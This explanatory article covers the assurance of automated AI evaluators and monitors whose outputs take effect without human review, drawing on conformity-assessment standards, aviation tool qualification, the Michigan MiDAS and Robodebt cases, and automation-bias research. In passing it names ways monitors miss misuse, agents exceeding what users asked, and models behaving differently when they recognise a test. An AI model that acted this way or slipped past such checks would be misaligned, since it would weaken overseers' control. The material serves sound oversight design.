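# Assuring automated AI evaluations and monitors whose outputs decide without human review

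## What unreviewed outputs are and what can be assured about them

An unreviewed output is a result from an automated system that takes effect in a decision before any person has checked it. In artificial intelligence, these outputs come from automated evaluators and monitors. An evaluator scores an AI system's outputs or behaviour, often before release; an evaluator that is itself a language model is called an LLM judge. A monitor watches a system in use and flags, blocks or reports events. Either can be used only to inform people, but its outputs become unreviewed when they directly trigger a consequence, such as releasing a model, leaving a request unanswered or closing a customer's account.

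Other fields relied on unreviewed machine outputs earlier. Rapid DNA instruments turn a cheek swab into a DNA profile without an analyst, and courts in many countries accept the reading of a breath-alcohol device as evidence. Governments and standards bodies developed procedures for deciding when to rely on such machines, and those procedures are a natural comparison for AI. This work is called assurance, which covers both the evidence that justifies relying on a system or its outputs and the process of producing that evidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word to accountancy and describes the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation.

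### Three arrangements of human involvement

The Australian government's *Key terms*, a glossary that covers AI agents, has three labels for a person's place in an automated process. With a human in the loop, a person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person supervises it as a whole and intervenes when needed. With the human out of the loop, the system decides without human interaction. For assurance, it helps to ask the narrower question of when a person first looks at a given result.

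Sometimes a person decides and the output is only advice. OpenAI uses the logs of its coding agent, Codex, in this way. When a security tool reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls and the approvals, then passes its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation. The marks that benchmark graders give a model's answers to test questions are usually advice too. People may never read the individual marks, but they weigh the total alongside other evidence before deciding.

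In other systems, a person can intervene after the output takes effect. A help page from OpenAI describes agent chats that the system pauses or ends as a precaution. Once the chat has stopped, the customer can open the findings, compare them with what the agent was supposed to do, and in some cases let it continue. Public bodies can also intervene at the level of a whole system. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of an administration that uses AI to prioritise inspections. Officials set the rules, audit the results and can suspend the system, but they do not check each case, so the individual outputs are unreviewed despite close oversight of the system.

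The remaining arrangement involves no person unless someone complains. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses automated classifiers to check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Depending on the classifier, a flagged request goes to a less capable model or gets no answer. The user sees a notice when the model switches and can report a mistake. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it does not promise a ruling on the individual request. The classifier's result can also determine whether a customer is charged, because Anthropic bills for some refusals that arrive before any output, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

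Account enforcement may also operate without human review, but Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* doesn't separate bans that software imposed alone from bans that an employee approved. It lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but the error rate for all bans is unknown outside the company because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans and outsiders can't tell how many of the others were mistaken. Anthropic also puts whole organisations on hold for unusual activity, and a member can then request a review.

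People can complain only if they know something happened. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one restriction aimed at AI development work weakened the model's answers without any notice to users, so those affected had no visible reason to complain. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company has since changed its approach, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists frontier model development among the areas where users can see the switch between models.

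Whether an output counts as reviewed is partly a legal question. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance of March 2026 from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a strict test for automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A person must assess each case before the decision applies, and must have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The guidance counts a manager who studies an employee's attendance data before issuing a warning as meaningfully involved, but not a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm and looks at a case only when the customer challenges it. By this test, a decision is also unreviewed if a person intervenes only after it applies, or approves it without the means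 to disagree.

An output checked only by other software is still unreviewed in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents an automated check that blocks certain Codex actions, such as sending credentials to untrusted destinations. Despite the name, the check's own results are unreviewed.

### The session monitor and the release grader

In the first of two invented cases, a company rents out AI agents that work for hours at a time, reading files, running commands and sending messages. A language model called the session monitor runs alongside each agent and reads the log of its actions. When the monitor classes a session as misuse, for example because the agent seems to be copying passwords to an outside server, it suspends the session. The agent stops in the middle of its task and the customer gets a notice. An employee reads the log only if the customer complains.

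The release grader belongs to a company that develops models. Before each release, the candidate model answers a fixed set of requests, many of them attempts to obtain dangerous help. An LLM judge grades every answer, and a program combines the grades into a score. If the score clears a threshold that staff set in advance, the model ships without anyone reading the answers first.

People chose the release threshold, which could be seen as deciding, but they took no part in the evaluation it was applied to. The ICO's guidance covers decisions about people and would not govern the release of a model, but its reasoning also applies here. The guidance distinguishes a system that only applies a human rule, such as accepting certain payment cards, from one that evaluates something, and it does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions. The release threshold is a simple human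 rule, whereas the score is an evaluation that the judge produced without human involvement.

The cases also differ in who finds out about a mistake. A wrongly suspended customer notices within minutes and has a reason to complain. If the release grader wrongly passes a model, no one is notified, and people the model later harms may never connect the harm to the grade. Complaints therefore give some protection against wrongful suspensions by the session monitor, but almost none against the release grader's worst error, which is passing a model it should have failed.

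### False positives and misses

The session monitor makes a false positive when it suspends a harmless session, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets misuse continue. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. To measure either, testers need a reference label for each test case, which is the answer they treat as correct. Usually experts supply the label, or testers build the case to be harmful or harmless. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how many suspensions are mistaken, because that also depends on how common misuse is.

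For the release grader, a true case is an unsafe model, so a miss means an unsafe model is released and a false positive means a safe one is held back. The LLM judge also makes errors on single answers, but how often it does so can be a poor guide to whether the release decision is right. Scattered misgradings may cancel out in the score, while a slight but consistent leniency towards one style of answer could push an unsafe model over the threshold.

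For a given classifier, fewer misses generally mean more false positives. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected the block to affect many legitimate users, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August 2026 it replaced the classifier with a retrained one and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks (switches to a less capable model) in its tests. Most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false positives, because the first classifier was so broad. But the figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, so by itself it measures neither specificity nor sensitivity. Anthropic also says it verified that the new version still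 generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which is a claim about misses but a much less precise one.

### Four objects of assurance

Error rates describe how software performs under test, but someone who has to rely on an unreviewed output needs to know more than that. The vocabulary standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) uses the word "object" for whatever has to meet the requirements. Its examples include products, installations, data, persons and organisations. For unreviewed outputs, it helps to distinguish four objects: the instrument, its installation and use, the organisation that runs or tests it, and the individual result.

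The instrument is one version of the session monitor product, including its model, instructions and threshold. Tests on labelled logs can show how often this version errs on logs of that kind.

Installation and use refers to the same monitor once it is connected to one company's agents and customers. If the monitor did well on complete logs but the company's software cuts long logs short to save money, the test results remain true for complete logs but don't describe how the monitor performs in use. A similar gap could arise with Anthropic's classifiers, which check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Content the user never typed can trigger them, and a test set made only of typed requests would not reveal how often. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a warning from the group CDT that audits before deployment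 may not fully capture how a system behaves in particular contexts.

The organisation using a monitor needs assurance too, because it can install a well-tested monitor properly and later switch to a new version without telling anyone, or leave complaints unanswered. Testers also need assurance, because their competence is the reason to believe their findings. But it is not evidence that the things they test are any good, since a careful laboratory may find that a monitor is poor.

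The single result is the suspension of one particular session. An error rate describes many cases and does not identify which ones were wrong. Even if the monitor rarely suspends harmless sessions, a customer who complains may have had one of them, and someone has to read the log to find out. OpenAI similarly tells users that a notice of an additional safety check does not by itself mean that it has found a violation. Nor does a correct suspension show that the monitor is reliable. A monitor that suspended every session would catch every misuser, and each of those suspensions would look like a success.

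Anyone who receives a statement about an AI evaluator should therefore first ask what the statement covers, or in the standard's term, its scope of attestation. For example, a statement that the release grader performs well on English chat conversations does not cover how well it grades a model that mainly runs commands on servers.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. ISO/IEC give distinct definitions to five of its terms that are easy to confuse in everyday speech. The examples apply these definitions to the two invented cases.

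| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure | A laboratory runs the session monitor on labelled logs and reports its sensitivity |
| Inspection | Examining an object and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones | An inspector checks whether one company's installation passes complete logs to the monitor |
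| Audit | Obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements | An auditor compares records of past releases with the developer's written release procedure |
| Certification | A third party's attestation about an object, other than accreditation | An independent body states in writing that the release grader meets a published standard |
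| Accreditation | A third party's attestation that a body which tests, inspects or certifies is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities | A national accreditation body recognises the laboratory that tests session monitors |

An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. Testing does not have to end in one. A laboratory can report the session monitor's sensitivity without judging whether it is high enough, but a certifier has to reach a conclusion. An attestation is not a legal guarantee, and it can lose its validity. The issuing body may repeat its checks, which the standard calls surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer meets the requirements. ISO does not certify anything itself, despite the phrase "ISO certified", and refers those who want a certificate to external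 bodies.

The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the person or organisation that provides the object or is the object, as when the developer tests its own release grader. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when a customer tries out the session monitor before buying it. The standard includes some regulators in this group because they represent the users they protect. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

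An outside firm's assessment is still first-party if the firm acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. First-party work may be excellent, and developers usually know their systems best. But a first-party attestation is a declaration, and calling it a certificate wrongly implies that it is independent.

All of these activities depend on a stated requirement. An auditor cannot determine how far the session monitor meets an expectation that a manager has never stated. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The standard allows a requirement to have almost any content, since it defines a specified requirement as any stated need or expectation, detailed or general. A developer could therefore write a requirement so weak that nearly any release grader would satisfy it, have an independent body check the grader against it, and receive a genuine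 certificate.

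## Deciding whether human review can be left out

The first step in writing a requirement for a monitor or evaluator is to decide whether its outputs should take effect without human review. That depends on what an error would do and how good the human review was that the software replaces. The decision is best made separately for each kind of output, because a system may be safe to leave unreviewed when it blocks something but not when it lets something through.

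### Five questions

Whether human review can be left out depends first on what the output triggers. The same flag might add a line to a dashboard, pause a task or close an account, and other software may then trigger further consequences. A designer who looked only at the fraud findings in the Michigan unemployment system described below would have missed most of the harm, because a finding led automatically to a penalty, then a demand for payment, then the seizure of tax refunds.

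The case for leaving out human review also depends on whether a decision's effect can be reversed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions, and its designers sorted actions partly by reversibility. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the user's project skip the classifier because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

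The person deciding should then look for a later step that would catch an error. A complaints procedure is one, but it works only for errors that someone notices. A second check that uses the same data and rule will usually repeat the mistake.

Whether human review can be left out also depends on how difficult the inputs are. One solution is to restrict them, as in the rule that allows unreviewed Rapid DNA results only from cheek swabs. For AI monitors, inputs are hard when users have a motive to disguise what they are doing, or when the answer depends on something the data doesn't contain, such as a person's intention.

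Finally, can the system abstain, passing the case to a person or a fuller test instead of giving a result? After blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. How well abstention works therefore depends on the arrangements for whoever receives the case.

Human review adds little when the person affected will notice a decision's effect and that effect is small or easy to undo. If the effect is serious and permanent and no later step would reveal a mistake, software should replace the reviewers only after tests show that it does at least as well as they did on the same kind of case. The software should abstain on inputs unlike those in the tests.

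### Applying the questions to the two cases

| Question | The session monitor suspends a session | The release grader passes a model |
|---|---|---|
| What does it trigger? | An agent stops in the middle of a task | The model ships to customers |
| Can the effect be reversed? | Usually, by restarting the agent, though a half-finished database change may need repair | The company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not the answers customers already have or any weights it has published |
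| Would a later step catch an error? | Yes, if the customer complains | Possibly, if monitors notice the model's behaviour in use |
| How hard are the inputs? | Hard: logs are long, and legitimate security work looks like misuse | Hard: the model is new, and its answers may differ from those on which staff tested the judge |
| Can the system abstain? | It can hold one suspicious action and ask an employee | It can withhold a pass when the score is close to the threshold |

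Requiring an employee to approve every suspension would give customers some protection against false positives, but an agent that really was copying passwords would continue while the employee read the log. The employee would see only the sessions the monitor had flagged, so this review could not reduce misses. The company can reasonably let suspensions take effect immediately, as long as staff can restart a session quickly. It should not let the same output permanently close a customer's account, because closure has a larger effect and there is time for an employee to review the case first.

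A failing score from the release grader can stand without human review, because it delays the release and staff who want to ship the model have a strong incentive to investigate it. They don't have that incentive when the model passes, so the developer should have people read a sample of answers before the model ships, unless it can show that the grader performs as well as those readers on models of this kind. The sample has to include answers marked safe, because a model passes wrongly when unsafe answers are marked safe.

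### Aviation's rule for unverified tools

Civil aviation has a formal version of this test. DO-178C is the main standard for showing that aircraft software is fit for certification, and DO-330 is the companion standard for the tools developers use to write and check that software. Under these standards, "qualifying" a tool means producing evidence that people can rely on it for a particular job.

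The developer first asks whether the tool will be used to show compliance with one of the standard's objectives. *FTP 1055*, a topic paper from an aviation software forum, explains that if it won't, the tool needs no qualification. If it will, the tool must be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* points out that most tools could introduce or overlook an error and most replace some work, so in practice the decision nearly always depends on whether the output is otherwise verified.

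The developer then works out how much evidence to produce. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the tool's role and on the criticality of the aircraft software, which runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effect would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, sets out the combinations:

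| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Fail to detect an error, while its results also justify dropping or reducing other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Fail to detect an error, with no other process dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

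A program that generates flight code belongs in the top row, and a program that checks test results belongs in the bottom row. The checking program moves up to the middle row if the developer also uses its results to justify skipping a different kind of test. Tools that build or check other tools may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output.

DO-178C also sets the level of confidence that qualification should provide. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes its statement that the purpose of qualification is to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool replaces. The benchmark is therefore the old process, including any faults it had.

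By analogy, the release grader would start in the bottom row, since it can miss a dangerous answer but can't put one into the model. If the developer cancelled its human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) because the grader's scores looked good, the grader would move to the middle row. If the developer also used the grades to train its next model, the grader would move to the top row, because its mistakes could shape the product itself. The analogy fits the session monitor less well, because the monitor acts while the product is running and so resembles the aircraft's own software more than a tool used to develop it.

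Other industries can adopt DO-330. According to a commentary hosted by AdaCore, the standard is domain-independent, and each domain should define its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification and at what level. A standard for AI evaluators could define such criteria too. However, qualifying a tool involves checking it against written requirements, and a developer can specify the correct output of a code checker much more exactly than what counts as a dangerous answer.

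The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, reaches a similar result. The developer first determines whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the developer then rates how likely they are to prevent or notice the tool's mistake. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification, medium confidence gives level 2, and anything lower gives level 3. ISO 26262 thus grades the later check, while in aviation it only matters whether there is one. Grading suits AI systems, where the later check is often partial, such as a customer who might complain. To put its session monitor at level 1, a company would have to argue that its staff and customers were very likely to catch a wrong result, which it could hardly do for misses.

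### Michigan's fraud determinations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find and decide cases of benefit fraud. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, filed by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the system spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned wages while claiming.

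MiDAS sent a questionnaire to people it had flagged, often through an online account that they might no longer use. If they did not reply within 10 days, or 14 days by post, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. It recorded the same finding if they replied but chose certain explanations from a list, such as "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

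After a lawsuit, Michigan reviewed its findings of unemployment fraud. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for people who had not appealed. The review reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases that a computer program had resolved, and 44% in another 22,589 cases that the program had started and then referred to an investigator.

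A more widely quoted figure is 93%, which University of Michigan (2024) gives as the system's error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made clear at the time that this figure came from an earlier review of only some cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it had reviewed, out of 53,633 that the system had flagged.

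A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Those findings were still wrong, because fraud requires intent. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the person had done. These rates therefore measure how often the agency could not support its accusation, which differs slightly from how often the accused were honest.

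The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but we can't tell from it how much, because the program may have referred different kinds of cases to them and the two groups are not clearly separated. In the federal case, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of all determinations potentially came from "auto-adjudication", whereas the 40,195 computer-resolved cases are 64% of those in the final count. The court remarked that the parties used the term inconsistently. Staff or software could carry out most stages of a case, so a case with an employee's name on it might still have been decided by software.

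More than two in five fraud findings were reversed even when an investigator was involved. One reason is that staff who made determinations used the same decision rules as the software. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to wages averaged over a quarter. An employee who accepts an averaged wage makes the same mistake as the program. In another 15% of reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. A useful reviewer would have done this before accusing anyone.

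MiDAS would have failed nearly all of the five questions. A fraud finding triggered heavy penalties. The later check was an appeal with a 30-day deadline, which many people missed because they had not learned of the finding. The inputs contained no direct evidence of intent, and the system treated silence as proof of fraud when it should have sent the case to a person. According to the court, the agency's staff had been reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, and a contractor recommended automation to change that culture.

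Formal reversals also came too late to undo the effects. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared the original findings void that September and later returned his money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants like him could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. Affected residents obtained a $20 million settlement after what the University of Michigan describes as a wait of nearly nine years.

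### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaging in much the same way. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income benefit recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, according to an overview that barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, officers checked about 20,000 files a year for relevant information, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment.

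Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. The system prompted recipients to explain discrepancies themselves. When they did not supply details, it could average their annual income across the year's fortnights and calculate a debt from the result. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the average was often wrong for people with irregular work. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as officers had previously checked in a year.

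The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), so debts based on incorrect data went out without review. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission also described the automation as extremely rigid, a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions. The government stopped raising debts from income averaging alone in November 2019 and reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020.

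The missing reviewers were only part of the problem. The calculation was unsound and the scheme was unlawful, and an officer told to approve averaged debts would have approved bad ones. The department also gave up its older practice of investigating what explained a discrepancy, and it stopped selecting which cases to pursue. Automation made it easy to pursue weak discrepancies that officers would have left alone, so the software handled harder cases than the officers had.

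In its formal recommendations on automation, the Robodebt Commission asked for a clear route to review for those affected, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. None of these recommendations requires a person to approve each decision, although one lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

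### How well people review

Having a person review every output, as the Michigan and Australian cases might suggest, helps only to the extent that the person catches errors, and the evidence on routine approvals is discouraging. People tend to rely too much on automated aids, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those participants did worse than participants without the aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be accurate.

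Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. The readers had all the evidence they needed in both conditions. A company that asks employees to confirm a session monitor's verdicts should expect something similar, particularly if the employees see the verdict before they read the log.

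*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) directly compares human approval with Anthropic's classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

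These numbers probably understate how well people can review commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, and the company that reports the result has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each would have blocked. But the pattern matches ordinary use, where users approve 97% of such prompts. Most of those prompts are harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little, but together with the experiment it suggests that many people click without reading.

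Results from real sessions point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are less certain because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

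In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

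So the choice depends heavily on which reviewer the software replaces. The classifier easily outperforms a tired user facing the sixtieth prompt of the day, but nobody has shown that it outperforms an engineer who reads one proposed change to a production database. In the same data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Rejecting a plan may just mean that the user wanted something else, but the difference at least suggests that people engage when the decisions are few and substantial, so presenting decisions that way may lead to more careful review.

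Before deciding whether to keep human review, a company can test its reviewers by adding logs with known answers to the queue of suspensions they check and counting how many mistakes they find. Without that measurement, the company has no evidence that the session monitor is as good as human review, or that human review makes the monitor safe.

Governments often assume the second claim. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting blame to the employee at the end of the process. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. Michigan's investigators,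 who applied the same rules as the program they were supposed to correct, are a good example of the ineffective oversight he described.

Accreditation bodies argue for keeping experts involved, usually to assess an organisation's competence rather than to review each output. NATA, Australia's national body for accrediting laboratories, says in *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that growing reliance on automated systems makes human oversight and expert judgement more important. It favours peer review, in which experienced professionals who understand the settings an organisation works in assess its competence. NATA offers no error rates to support this, and it has an interest in continued demand for assessors. Its argument is still compatible with unreviewed outputs, because an expert can examine a laboratory's methods without checking each result. Assessors are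 also less exposed to the fatigue seen in Anthropic's study, since they make a few large judgements on a visit instead of hundreds of small ones.

### What the law requires

For some decisions, the law limits whether human review can be left out, whatever the error rates are. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation can make the decision without human review, but it must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest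 the decision.

An organisation that only produces a score can still be making an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and supplied it to banks. When a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

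The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells session monitoring as a service. Suppose the firm sends the company renting out the agents only a misuse score for each individual customer, and that company cuts off nearly everyone who scores above 90. If losing access significantly affected those customers, for instance because they depended on the agents for their living, the monitoring firm might be the one making the decision. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not help a corporate customer.

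Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy, and the article does not generally require anyone to approve each output. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for fields such as policing and border control.

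Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in amendments that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Neither the session monitor nor the release grader is clearly on the list. The monitor could be covered if an employer used the logs to evaluate the staff who direct the agents, because the list includes monitoring workers' performance and behaviour.

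## Measuring the error rates of an evaluator or monitor

A company that wants software to decide without human review needs to know how often the software is wrong on the cases it will handle. Measuring this is the main task of validation, which is testing that shows a method is fit for a stated use. Staff define what they are measuring, draw a sample, determine the correct answer for each case, estimate the error rates with their uncertainty, and compare the result with a limit. They have to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise the company could always choose one that its system meets.

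### Defining what is measured

An error rate needs a unit, such as errors per action or per session. The session monitor checks individual actions but suspends whole sessions, so customers care about the rate per session. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 and a typical session contains 100 actions, it will suspend about 1% of harmless sessions.

Staff also have to write down what counts as a violation or a success. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a different time horizon for each of three scoring rules and did not consider the figures robust. The same model could therefore pass or fail a release rule based on the time horizon, depending on the scoring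 rule.

A similar choice is whether a test score should describe only the questions in the test or the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this choice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The summary in NIST's *New Report* calls the first measure benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The release grader uses a fixed set of requests, but the company wants to know how the model answers dangerous requests in general, so the company should report the wider interval. NIST has also drafted broader guidance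 on benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Keller and colleagues also fitted a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It can also separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both table puzzles and logic problems, but on the table puzzles they were more consistent when repeating the same question and varied more from one question to the next. For the release grader, inconsistent answers to the same request would be a reason to ask it several times, and large differences between requests would be a reason to add more requests.

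### Drawing the sample

Suppose the session monitor watches 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 1,000 are true violations. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about ten violations, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Labelling only the suspended sessions takes less work and shows what share of suspensions were right, but it can't measure misses, because the monitor didn't suspend those sessions. If the monitor misses 100 violations a month, staff would have to read about 10,000 unsuspended sessions to find one.

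The company can measure the two error rates more efficiently by using different material for each. For false positives, it can run the monitor on ordinary traffic without letting it suspend anything. Nearly all of these sessions are harmless, so staff need to read only the flagged ones and count the mistakes. For sensitivity, the company needs a collection of known violations, from past incidents and from testers who misuse agents on purpose. The measured sensitivity applies to violations like those in the collection. A monitor that catches 90% of the testers' attempts may catch a much smaller share of thefts spread over several days.

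The number of sessions can also overstate how much evidence there is. If one customer runs the same job every night, the company may learn little more from 10,000 of that customer's sessions than from the first few. A sample should therefore cover many customers and kinds of work.

The test cases must be different from the ones staff used to improve the system. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, applies this even to informal changes, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording the judge's instructions. After such changes, the judge fits those cases better than it will fit new ones, so testing it on them understates its errors. The release grader poses a further difficulty because a tested model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

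### Setting reference labels

Experts who supply reference labels should work independently and without seeing the software's verdict. Otherwise they may repeat its mistakes, as the radiologists described earlier did. Staff who read only flagged sessions already know the verdict, so the company should mix in unflagged ones.

Testers can also set labels by construction, as many coding benchmarks do with prewritten tests that accept or reject the software a model produces. In 2026 OpenAI audited two such benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found grading faults in both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found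 that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully.

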